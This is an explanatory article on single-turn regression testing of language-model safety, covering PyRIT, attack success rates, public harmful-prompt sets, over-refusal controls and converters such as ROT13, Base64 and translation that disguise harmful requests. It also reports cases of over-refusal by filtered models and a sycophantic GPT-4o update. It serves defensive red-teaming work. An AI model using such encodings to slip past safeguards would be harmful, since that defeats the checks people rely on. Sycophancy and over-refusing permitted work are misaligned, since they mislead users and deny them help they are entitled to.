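# Single-turn bulk prompt-sending as a safety regression test for language models

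## What the test does and which question it answers

A single-turn safety regression test checks whether a new version of a language model gives harmful answers more often than the previous version. Testers keep a large, fixed set of harmful requests, send each one to the model as a separate message, and count how many it fulfills. When the model changes, they send the same set again and compare the counts. Many teams also send encoded or translated versions of the requests, because a model may answer these even when it refuses the plain version.

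The method comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun old tests after each change because a fix in one place can break something elsewhere. Under the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, quoted in the software-testing company imbus' glossary entry *regression testing*, such tests follow modifications to the tested item "or to its operational environment". Whether a set of test cases is sufficient, according to the standard, depends on what has changed.

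In ordinary software, one failed regression test points to a bug. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, showed why this does not hold for language models. They had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family label online comments as toxic or non-toxic and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of labels went from right to wrong. Even among the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% changed at least one label from right to wrong. Those models are now outdated, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that in newer models, too, particular answers get worse while the average improves.

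A test on a language model therefore has to measure rates over many requests. Ma and colleagues recommend computing a rate for each group of similar cases and failing the test when a group's rate crosses a threshold. A single overall rate is too coarse, as their own data show. In one of their two datasets, toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the material but accounted for 90% of the regressions.

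### Why a model update calls for a rerun

An operator can change a deployed model's behaviour through its training, its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), the filters around it, or the hardware and software that serve it.

New training does not always make a model safer. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to perform harmless tasks, such as translating or summarising, on texts that contained harmful material. They paired 1,357 harmful passages with nine tasks, which produced 12,213 answers per model, and used OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic content classifier, to label each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers at an average rate of 0.355, compared with 0.217 for the company's much older GPT-4 Turbo.

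That average combines categories in which the models ranked differently. On violent passages, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers on about 7.3 of the nine tasks, against 1.6 for GPT-4 Turbo, but on sexual passages the newer model did better, with 2.8 against 3.7. The labels are also rough, since the better classifiers agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time in a sample of 600 answers. It is also debatable whether translating a hateful text is a harm, since court translators do it routinely. Still, the overall gap is wide, and both models faced the same passages, tasks and classifier, though the classifier could account for part of the gap if it errs differently on the two models' prose.

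Similar reversals occur in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), four of nine successor models behaved worse than their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The GPT line worsened by 14.9 percentage points.

Changing the system prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses, even without retraining. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), adding one safety instruction raised GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive requests from 2.3% to 13.3%, while GPT-4.1's fell slightly, from 3.3% to 1.7%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) helps explain such shifts. It finds that system prompts mostly affect a model's general readiness to refuse, rather than its ability to tell safe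 requests from unsafe ones. So if a model gives fewer harmful answers after a prompt change, it may only be refusing more requests of every kind, and a test suite must include harmless requests to detect this.

A test can also miss the effects of a small edit. The AI company Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool to keep answers short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line and now plans to run a broad suite for every change to that prompt. The drop was in coding quality, but a safety suite that is too narrow can miss a change in the same way.

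Filters are separate programs that block a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Loosening a filter changes what users receive even if the model stays the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) gives filters their own test objectives, separate from those for the code that calls the model and for the surrounding application.

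Changes in how a model is served are the hardest to see from outside. Operators often store a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantization. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) warns that this can weaken safety behaviour that was trained and checked at full precision. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) raises the question of whether batching, where a server processes several requests together, can also weaken it.

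Technical faults can also make a model worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and the company's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting. The decline was again in quality. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It reports that a database function written with Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change may be the cause, but the trial was small and manual, and ordinary randomness in the model's output would explain the failure just as well.

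### One request through the pipeline

Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) illustrates how the software for this test works. It began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts for the company's AI red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find their weaknesses. Microsoft released it as an open framework in February 2024. The main gain Microsoft reported was speed. In one exercise on a Copilot system, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and evaluated the answers in hours instead of weeks. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes six components: datasets, converters, targets, scorers, a memory, and orchestrators that combine the other five. In Microsoft's current documentation, components called attacks do the combining.

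PyRIT takes a seed prompt, the request in its plain form, from a dataset and passes it to a converter, a function that rewrites prompts. For example, ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turns "How do I bake bread?" (a harmless stand-in for a harmful request) into "Ubj qb V onxr oernq?" Testers can stack converters, for instance to translate a prompt and then encode the translation. They can also send the seed prompts unconverted to get a baseline.

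The converted text goes to the target, which may be a bare model or a whole product with its system prompt and filters. The choice of target determines what the test can detect. A test that calls the bare model, for example, cannot detect that somebody has switched off a filter.

Next, the target's reply goes to the judge, which PyRIT calls a scorer. A judge can be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model. For this test, it returns 1 if the reply delivers what the seed prompt asked for and 0 if it does not. The judge needs the original request because a converted prompt such as "Ubj qb V onxr oernq?" is unreadable until decoded. PyRIT's memory therefore keeps the original prompt, the converted prompt, the reply and the score. Without a configured judge, PyRIT marks the outcome as undetermined, even when the reply is a plain refusal.

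Once all the requests are complete, the testers average the stored verdicts for the whole suite and for each converter or type of harm.

Another widely known tool is garak, which NVIDIA developed to probe language models for vulnerabilities in a structured way. Lopez Munoz and colleagues contrast its focus on language models with PyRIT's support for images, audio and multi-turn conversations.

Microsoft's *Single-Turn Attacks*, a page of the PyRIT documentation, describes these attacks as fast and cheap because they don't need a second model to steer a conversation, with the exception of a few that use another model to prepare the one message. A suite of 1,000 seed prompts, sent plain and through each of four converters, takes 5,000 requests and 5,000 verdicts. The requests can all run in parallel because none has to wait for the answer to another. *Lessons learned from replicating a study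 on information-retrieval based test case prioritization* (2022) notes that in large software projects, a full rerun can be so expensive that testers run the critical cases first.

Single-turn sending is also easy to repeat, because testers can fix the exact text of each prompt in advance and send it to both versions of the model. In a longer conversation, the attacker's second message depends on the model's first reply, so two versions that reply differently soon get different prompts.

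### What the success rate estimates

The share of requests that get a harmful answer is the attack success rate, or ASR. For n seed prompts P₁ to Pₙ,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

Here τ is the converter (for the baseline it leaves the prompt unchanged), L(τ(Pᵢ)) is the target's reply, and J is the judge's verdict on that reply, 0 or 1. If the judge flags 30 replies out of 1,000, the ASR is 0.03.

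The number is hard to dispute as a description of one run, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people use it to claim more, for instance that one system is safer than another. They compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures are facts about the patients in the trial. Anyone who calls the new treatment superior is also making a claim about patients outside the trial, and assuming that three-year survival is the right thing to measure, whatever the side effects or cost.

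On this view an ASR is an estimate. The quantity behind it, which statisticians call the estimand, is the probability that an attack succeeds, and this probability has no definite value until someone has settled three things. One is the distribution D of requests: which harmful requests count, and how much weight each kind gets. Another is the success criterion s, which states what makes an answer harmful. The last is the set of conditions, such as what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has and how many attempts are allowed. For a single attempt with a given converter, the estimand is

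$$\alpha = \Pr_{P\sim D}\big[\,s\big(L(\tau(P));\,P\big)=1\,\big]$$

This has the same form as the ASR, except that the test replaces D with a finite list of prompts and s with a fallible judge. The criterion s is what an expert who applied the written policy perfectly would decide, and testers can rarely observe it directly. A criterion can also be precise but useless, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of a rule that calls an answer undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

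They argue that two success rates can be meaningfully compared when two conditions hold. First, the estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence. A doctor would not compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, yet published studies have compared a rate that gives each request one try with a rate that counts any success in several hundred tries. Second, each ASR must be a valid measurement of its estimand. The prompts must be actually harmful and representative of D, and the judge must follow s closely enough that its mistakes do not create or hide a difference. A larger sample fixes neither problem because it reduces only random error.

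A frozen suite makes the estimands largely comparable, since both versions get the same prompts, converters, settings and number of attempts. Validity has to be checked separately, because a judge that misreads the new version's style of refusal will report a regression that never happened. Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers often cannot correct such faults afterwards unless they logged their data in fine detail, which is a good reason to keep every prompt, reply and verdict along with the final percentage.

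### Three questions to keep apart

Readers may take a single attack success rate (ASR) to show whether this version has got worse on these prompts, how safe it is in use, or whether it would withstand a determined attacker. Each of these questions has a different estimand.

A regression test is best suited to finding out whether a version has got worse on these prompts. For this purpose, testers can treat the suite as the whole population, so they don't have to argue that the prompts represent anything else. Let pᵢ be the probability that the version gives a harmful answer to prompt i under the fixed settings. The estimand is then the plain average of the pᵢ. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance variation in the replies, the judge's accuracy, and whether the settings stayed the same.

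Even here, the average can hide changes, because ten new failures and ten new refusals cancel out. *RADE* (2026) proposes also measuring the share of requests whose outcome type differs between two consecutive versions. A value above zero isn't necessarily a failure, since the changes may be improvements, but testers can use the changed outcomes to decide which replies to read. The paper also recommends running a fresh set of requests alongside the permanent one.

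A model's safety in use depends on what people actually send it. Most of this is harmless, and some is harmful in ways that no suite of forbidden requests covers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it four days after the rollout started. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, and no deployment test tracked sycophancy. A suite of harmful requests could have returned a clean and correct result for that version.

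A determined attacker chooses requests deliberately, so the model's weakest point matters much more to them than its average. Even an ASR of 0.002 on 1,000 prompts means that two requests got through, which is enough for someone who wanted either answer. Attackers can also retry, reword a request after a refusal, or work towards it over several turns. When Microsoft released PyRIT, it said that single-turn attacks take less computing time, that multi-turn attacks behave more like a real adversary, and that people still have to probe by hand to find blind spots.

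## Choosing and freezing the prompts

The seed prompts determine which harms a suite can detect. Many testers start from public sets that researchers released in 2023 and 2024 to compare attacks on language models. These sets are old for the field but still in use. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, reports results on three of them, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench.

### The main sources

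AdvBench (2023) is the oldest of these four prompt sets. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) notes that a language model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, wrote its requests. HarmBench followed in 2024, and its categories include cybercrime, chemical weapons and copyright violations, according to *Self-ReSET* (2026). StrongREJECT, also from 2024, consists of handmade requests. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) calls them more realistic and specific than those in AdvBench, some of which are too vague to answer. JailbreakBench (2024) is small but covers a broad range of categories, which include expert advice, government decision-making, malware and fraud, according to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

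SORRY-Bench (2024) has the same number of requests in each of its many narrow categories and includes reworded and translated versions of them. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes practice prompts for its AILuminate benchmark but keeps the official test prompts secret. Developers also build private prompt sets from incidents in which their own models responded badly.

| Set | Size | Categories | Access | Known faults |
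|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | No labels | Public | Many near-copies, some vague requests |
| HarmBench | 400 text, 110 with images | 7 | Public | Some near-copies |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Labelled by type of harm | Public | Models refuse almost all of it in plain form |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 10 | Public | 45 requests overlap with older sets |
| SORRY-Bench | Equal number per category | Many, narrow | Public | Builds on older sets |
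| AILuminate | Practice and official sets | Broad list of hazards | Partly hidden | Outsiders cannot inspect the official prompts |
| Private incident sets | Varies | Follow the developer's policy | Hidden | Selected for an earlier model's failures |

Combining the public sets adds less new material than their sizes suggest. Wang and colleagues merged 200 HarmBench requests with all of AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and wrote 30 more because none of the three sets covered privacy or suicide and self-harm. They compared all 1,063 requests by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and dropped 183 as duplicates, which left only 360 AdvBench requests in the final pool. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) class StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench as derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench. Similar results on all five sets are therefore weaker confirmation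 than similar results on five independent sets.

### Which sets still separate models

Models now refuse most of these requests in plain form. Across ten models, Golchin and Wetter measured mean baseline ASRs of 3.86% on AdvBench, 3.54% on StrongREJECT and 10.55% on HarmBench. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes recent models' scores on the company's own standard set of disallowed requests as close to perfect, and the set as no longer useful for measuring incremental changes. The card also reports that gpt-5-thinking gave safe answers 99.5% to 99.9% of the time on a "StrongReject" test. That test wraps known jailbreaks around OpenAI's own prompts, so its results are not comparable with scores on the public set of 313.

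In plain form, AdvBench and StrongREJECT prompts largely no longer distinguish between well-trained models. JailbreakBench probably has the same problem because it overlaps so much with older sets. HarmBench still distinguishes between these models slightly better.

A formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, helps explain why such sets lose their value. Wang and colleagues use it to place prompts and models on one scale. Written for harmful answers, it is

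$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\theta-\beta}}$$

where p is the chance of a harmful answer, θ is the model's resistance and β is the prompt's difficulty. Suppose an update lowers θ by 1. On a prompt that the model answered harmfully half the time, p rises from 50% to 73%. On a prompt where p was 1%, it rises only to 2.7%. The same deterioration is obvious on borderline prompts and easy to miss on those that the model almost always refuses.

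Easy prompts are still useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks of all kinds were highly saturated, but notes that a saturated test can still serve as a coarse filter. If an update accidentally removed much of a model's safety training, AdvBench would show it at once. A good suite therefore keeps some easy prompts and adds many borderline ones.

Developers can find borderline prompts in their own logs. OpenAI replaced its standard set with Production Benchmarks, which resemble difficult conversations from real use. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. Most have several turns, so a single-turn suite can use the same method but needs its own prompts. The harder set revealed differences between models. In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-main did significantly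 worse than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's reviewers rated the failures in the second as low in severity.

A prompt set chosen from the old version's failures favours the new version. Suppose an old model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 1,000 prompts, and testers keep the 100 or so on which it fails. Its recorded attack success rate on those prompts is 100%, but a rerun would give about 10%. A new model with exactly the same behaviour would also score about 10% and appear much safer. Testers should therefore rerun the old version on the finished set. The comparison is still biased if the set concentrates on the old model's real weaknesses, because the new model may have different ones. OpenAI similarly expected older models to do badly on its fixed jailbreak prompts, because attackers had designed the prompts to break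 those models.

### Would a full answer break the rule?

Some prompts in sets meant to be harmful do not ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues audited 160 prompts that Chu and others had written for a large comparison of jailbreak methods, ten for each of 16 categories from companies' usage policies. Chu and others reported baseline attack success rates from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models they tested, to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B. In categories such as adult content, baseline rates reached 0.8 to 0.94.

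Many of the prompts were innocuous. One in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps. The auditors compared all ten prompts in the "political activities" category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. A full answer would clearly have broken the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several prompts asked whether the model could do something, without asking it to do so. Others left out so much detail that a sensible response would be to request more.

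Such prompts distort the total in a predictable way. If h is the share of acceptable prompts in a set, a the ASR on the truly harmful ones and b the rate at which the judge records a success on the acceptable ones, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = (1-h)\,a + h\,b$$

Suppose 30% of the prompts in a set are acceptable, and a model answers all of those but only 2% of the harmful ones. If the judge counts every answer as a success, the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.314. An update that made the model refuse the acceptable prompts would lower the ASR and look like a gain in safety.

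For each candidate prompt, testers should ask whether a full and competent answer would break the written rule that the prompt is supposed to test. Many benchmarks lack such a rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks and found that 66% did not explicitly specify the risks they test for.

Two reviewers can read each prompt beside the rule, describe in a sentence what a complete answer would contain, and decide independently whether that answer would be a violation. They discard prompts that fail this check. If a prompt only asks whether the model can help, they rewrite it as a direct request, and they add any necessary details that are missing. They can count borderline prompts separately from the main total. The reviewers should also save a dated copy of the rule with the suite, because a policy change can make a violating request acceptable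 or the reverse, and OpenAI has changed its usage policy several times since the 160 prompts appeared.

### Near-duplicates and category weights

A prompt can pass this check and still add almost nothing to the suite because it nearly duplicates other prompts. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counts 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests (4.6%) as slight variations on a single request for bomb-making instructions. If an update changes how a model treats that request, the ASR can move by 4.6 percentage points, which is more than the mean rate that Golchin and Wetter measured.

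Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests have a near-identical partner at a similarity of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues used the same 0.85 threshold and kept 360 of the 520 requests. Both results can be right because removing duplicates normally leaves one request from each group of copies, whereas a count of unique requests leaves out the whole group. Similarity scores also depend on the program that computes them, so a suite's documentation should name both the program and the threshold.

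Many attack studies avoid most of the repetition by using a subset of 50 AdvBench prompts, as *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks* does. But with only 50 prompts, each one accounts for two percentage points of the result. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) also argues that a pruned version of AdvBench is susceptible to noise because it has almost one request per topic. A larger suite can keep several wordings of a request and count their average as one result.

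The mix of categories affects the total as well. If category c has weight w_c and success rate r_c, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \sum_c w_c\, r_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

Suppose version A gives harmful answers to 2% of fraud requests and 20% of drug requests, while version B does so for 6% and 10%. If the two categories are weighted equally, A scores 11% and B scores 8%, so B looks safer. If fraud makes up 80% of the suite, A scores 5.6% and B scores 6.8%, so A looks safer even though neither model has changed.

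Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how the choice of prompts can affect the overall score. *Section 8*, an online summary of the results, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the gap came from a newly added category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. If that category accounted for the whole gap, it made up at most about 7% of the requests. Doubling the number of requests in the category would have roughly doubled the gap, and leaving the category out would have made the two models' scores almost equal.

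There is no standard way to set the weights. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, lists composite scores that use equal weights, weights by domain and weights inversely related to difficulty. With equal weights, how much a broad area of harm counts depends on how finely it is divided. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) uses the same number of prompts for each of 335 narrowly defined risks, so an area with more subdivisions counts for more.

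Prompts may also be harder in one category than in another, so a high failure rate in one category does not by itself show that the model is weaker there. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate. Testers can weight categories by severity or by how often users make such requests, but they should fix the weights before the run. They should also publish the failure rate for each category so that others can apply different weights.

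### Leakage into training

Public prompts can end up in the data that developers use to train new models. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* and name such contamination as a cause of inflated scores. In a safety test, a contaminated model may learn to refuse the exact requests in the suite while still answering similar ones. Its ASR then falls even though the model is no safer in general. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testers who compare two versions of a model without knowing that the developers trained the newer version on the benchmark. The testers follow the same procedure both times, but the two results no longer measure the same thing.

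Checking for exact copies does not solve this, because it misses paraphrases. When Wang and colleagues compared their pool of prompts with 8,688 validation prompts, they found no exact matches in the harmful-request category, but a comparison of embeddings found 47 close paraphrases. AdvBench is a particular risk because splitting it at random into training and test prompts will leave near-copies on both sides.

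Hidden prompts are better protected from leakage, but outsiders cannot check their quality. A team can publish half of its prompts and hide the other half, using the same categories and methods for both. If a new version's ASR falls only on the public half, leakage is a likely explanation. In a related approach, OpenAI takes half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker model that it did not use to generate training data. These prompts test whether resistance extends beyond the attacks seen in training.

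### Freezing the suite

Once the prompts have passed these checks, testers freeze them so that every version of the model gets exactly the same text. For each prompt, they record an identifier, the exact wording, the category and weight, and the rule that a full answer would break. Wang and colleagues also store each prompt's source, source version, download date and original identifier, so that anyone can trace it back to its origin.

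Testers can detect accidental edits with a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character, such as a straight apostrophe to a curly one, produces a different string. Testers compute the hash when they freeze the prompt file and again before each run. If the strings match, they can be confident that the file is unchanged. A version number also shows people what kind of change was made. A team might go from 2.0 to 2.1 when it corrects a label, and to 3.0 when it changes prompts and old results are no longer comparable with new ones.

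Teams that cannot run the whole set can draw a random sample once and reuse it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) used seed 42 to draw 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and gave every model the same ones. A seed is a starting number that makes a random-number generator repeat the same sequence. It reproduces the sample only if the underlying list and the sampling code stay the same, so testers should also save the identifiers of the prompts they drew.

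A testing tool's default settings may neither select prompts carefully nor keep them fixed. According to Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters*, PyRIT's preconfigured red-teaming scenario loads four random HarmBench requests unless the user chooses otherwise. The documentation's sample run uses two requests and reports an overall success rate of 0%. Such a run can confirm that the connection, target and judge work, but it cannot serve as a regression suite. If PyRIT draws four requests at random from HarmBench's 400 text requests, two runs will have no request in common about 96% of the time, so the tester would usually be comparing two model versions on entirely different prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in ten would pass all four about two-thirds of the time.

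Users can pass PyRIT an explicit list of prompts. The example in the documentation limits the list to two, so a regression suite based on it has to remove that limit. Microsoft's *Sending a Million Prompts* recommends loading prompts and their metadata from a file into a database so that testers can reuse them. The guide's own example keeps only five prompts in temporary memory, but it recommends permanent storage for real work.

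### Harmless requests as a control

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. Similarly, when Naphade and colleagues tested 14 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores only because moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The result does not show whether the filters target harmful prompts or would block any message on a sensitive subject.

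Testers can answer that question with a second frozen set, made up of harmless requests. They use it mainly to measure the over-refusal rate, which *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) defines as the share of harmless prompts that get a refusal or an unhelpful reply. The best-known public set, XSTest, has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. They include questions like how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench-Hard has 1,320 prompts, which a language model rewrote and several moderation systems screened.

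Testers can also match harmless requests to the harmful ones. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) pairs AdvBench prompts with harmless versions that differ by only a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a book. These versions keep the sentence structure but lose the alarming words, so a model that merely reacts to keywords will answer them correctly. XSTest is the better guide to over-refusal because its harmless prompts contain alarming words, so such a model will refuse them.

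Simple harmless prompts are useful for checking converters, which rewrite prompts into forms such as ROT13. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent a harmless control question through the same attacks as their harmful prompts to see whether the model could still answer questions in that form. If a model cannot answer a question about baking bread in ROT13, its failure to help with a harmful request in ROT13 doesn't show whether it was willing to help.

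The harmless set should go to the same target as the harmful one, since filters often cause more refusals than the model itself. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five safety classifiers on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. Refusals also affected independent tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells with extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of questions in those two fields. In another benchmark, the system refused about 35% of tasks and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who did not notice the switch would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's answers.

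An update is easier to interpret from both rates than from either alone. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the failure rate on harmful requests rose from 0.73% to 2.16%, while over-refusal fell from 0.71% to 0.06%. Most of the new failures were in the drugs category, so a specific gap in training or policy is a more likely explanation than a general increase in willingness to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar combination, with few refusals of harmless requests but somewhat more bad answers to single-turn harmful ones than recent Claude models gave. The two goals need not conflict, however, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both compared with its predecessors.

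### Refreshing the suite

A frozen suite becomes less useful as models learn to refuse its prompts, policies change and new kinds of misuse appear. If testers replace the whole suite, they can no longer compare new results with earlier ones. The safest approach is to keep part of the suite unchanged, add new prompts, and run the complete old and new suites together once, using the same judge on both model versions being compared.

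Suppose the old version scores 2% on the old suite and 9% on the new one, while the new version scores 2% on the old suite and 10% on the new one. Most of the difference between the old version's score on the old suite and the new version's score on the new suite comes from harder prompts, although those two scores alone would look like a serious regression.

Naphade and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they rewrote all the prompts of AIR-BENCH 2024. They ran 14 models on the old and new English prompts and used one judge to score the answers from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. The models scored 0.06 lower on average on the new prompts, but the effect varied widely. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and from second place to seventh among the 12 models not shielded by a filter. Subtracting 0.06 from every old score would therefore not have made the old and new results comparable.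 The old prompts may have leaked into some models' training data, or the new ones may be more effective at eliciting compliance because of their natural wording and appeals to authority. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

Wang and colleagues propose a more formal way to connect old and new prompts. They keep the difficulty values of a core set fixed, run each new prompt 40 times on each of nine reference models, and then estimate its difficulty on the existing Rasch scale. This takes many more requests than a simple overlap run, but it lets testers compare models that have answered different prompts, as long as the Rasch model fits the data.

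Testers should say which prompts they retire and why. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI published results for the old standard set next to those for its replacement and said it would soon stop reporting the old one. The GPT-6 Astra card names two prompt-injection tests that OpenAI dropped because recent models had saturated them. It also warns against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier cards, since policies, graders and datasets have changed. Valid reasons for retiring a prompt include a leak, a change in the rule it tests, and years of refusals by every version. Testers should decide before seeing the new version's answers, because otherwise they could hide a regression by removing the prompts that revealed it.

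## Encoding and translating the prompts

In 2023, *Jailbroken* proposed an explanation for why a model may answer an encoded or translated request that it refuses in plain form. A model first learns from a very wide range of text, including many languages and some codes. Its later safety training covers a much narrower range, so the model can follow instructions in forms in which it never learned to refuse. The paper calls this mismatched generalization. The models it tested are long obsolete, but testers still use this explanation to guide their choice of converters.

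Encoding and translating the prompts matters for regression testing because reading ability tends to improve from one version to the next. A new version may answer requests written in a code that its predecessor could not read, and a suite of plain prompts cannot detect this change.

### Types of converter

Microsoft's *Converters* lists 82 converters for PyRIT, of which 63 turn text into other text. It divides these 63 into those that use a language model and those that don't. For a regression test, it helps to divide them further.

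| Type | What it changes | "hello world" might become | Same output every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Every character, by a fixed rule | uryyb jbeyq | Yes |
| Character noise | Capitals, spacing or spelling | heLlo wOrld | Only with a fixed rule or a saved random seed |
| Translation | The language | bonjour le monde | Not guaranteed |
| Model-written paraphrase | The wording, tone or tense | greetings, everyone | No |

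Most encodings are reversible, so testers can check them automatically by decoding each prompt and comparing it with the seed. One PyRIT converter gives the same output every time but can't be reversed, because it keeps only the first letter of each word. It turns "tell me how to cut down a tree" into "t m h t c d a t". Encodings also make prompts longer. Base64, which writes any data in letters, digits and a few symbols, adds about a third, and PyRIT's binary converter writes 16 digits for each character.

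Translation and paraphrasing usually need a second language model. Microsoft's *1. Converters with LLMs* warns that such converters are much slower than fixed rules and recommends using a rule where possible. A more serious problem for regression testing is that the second model may word the same prompt differently on each run. In Microsoft's example, a paraphrasing converter rewrote an instruction about cutting down a tree as a question about the steps.

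Even rephrasing an instruction as a question can affect the result. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that six of eight models were 1 to 13 percentage points less likely to fulfil harmful requests phrased as questions than as instructions. If the converter happened to write instructions for the old model version and questions for the new one, the new version could look safer even if it wasn't.

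Testers should generate translations and paraphrases once, check them, and store the text in the frozen suite. The check is necessary because the model that writes them may refuse to rewrite a harmful prompt, soften it, or leave out the detail that made it harmful. It also helps to record which model wrote each text and the instructions it received. If the team later switches to a better translator, the suite changes and should get a new version number.

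### Stacking converters and counting the cost

When testers stack converters, the order changes the result. ROT13 turns "hello world" into "uryyb jbeyq", and Base64 turns that into dXJ5eWIgamJleXE=. In the opposite order, Base64 first produces aGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=, which ROT13 turns into nTIfoT8tq29loTD=.

These strings look alike but pose different problems. Decoding dXJ5eWIgamJleXE= from Base64 gives scrambled words that a reader may recognise as a simple cipher. Decoding nTIfoT8tq29loTD= in the same way gives nonsense, because the reader has to undo ROT13 first. A model might decode only one of them, so the suite's records should include the order in which the encodings were applied. Order also matters when paraphrasing. An example in Microsoft's documentation paraphrases the prompt before putting dashes between its letters, because the reverse order would ask a model to paraphrase a string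 of separated letters.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With 500 seed prompts, ten converters and every ordered pair of two different converters, a full run takes

$$500 \times (1 + 10 + 10 \times 9) = 50{,}500$$

requests, where the 1 is the baseline. Adding every ordered set of three different converters would bring the total to 410,500.

Testers can drop some pairs of encodings because they duplicate others. For example, Atbash (which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on) and ROT13 together turn "hello world" into "fibby qyvbj" in either order, so testers need only one of the two pairs. Other pairs lose information. Base64 distinguishes uppercase from lowercase letters and Morse code does not, so nobody can reliably decode text that has gone through Base64 and then Morse.

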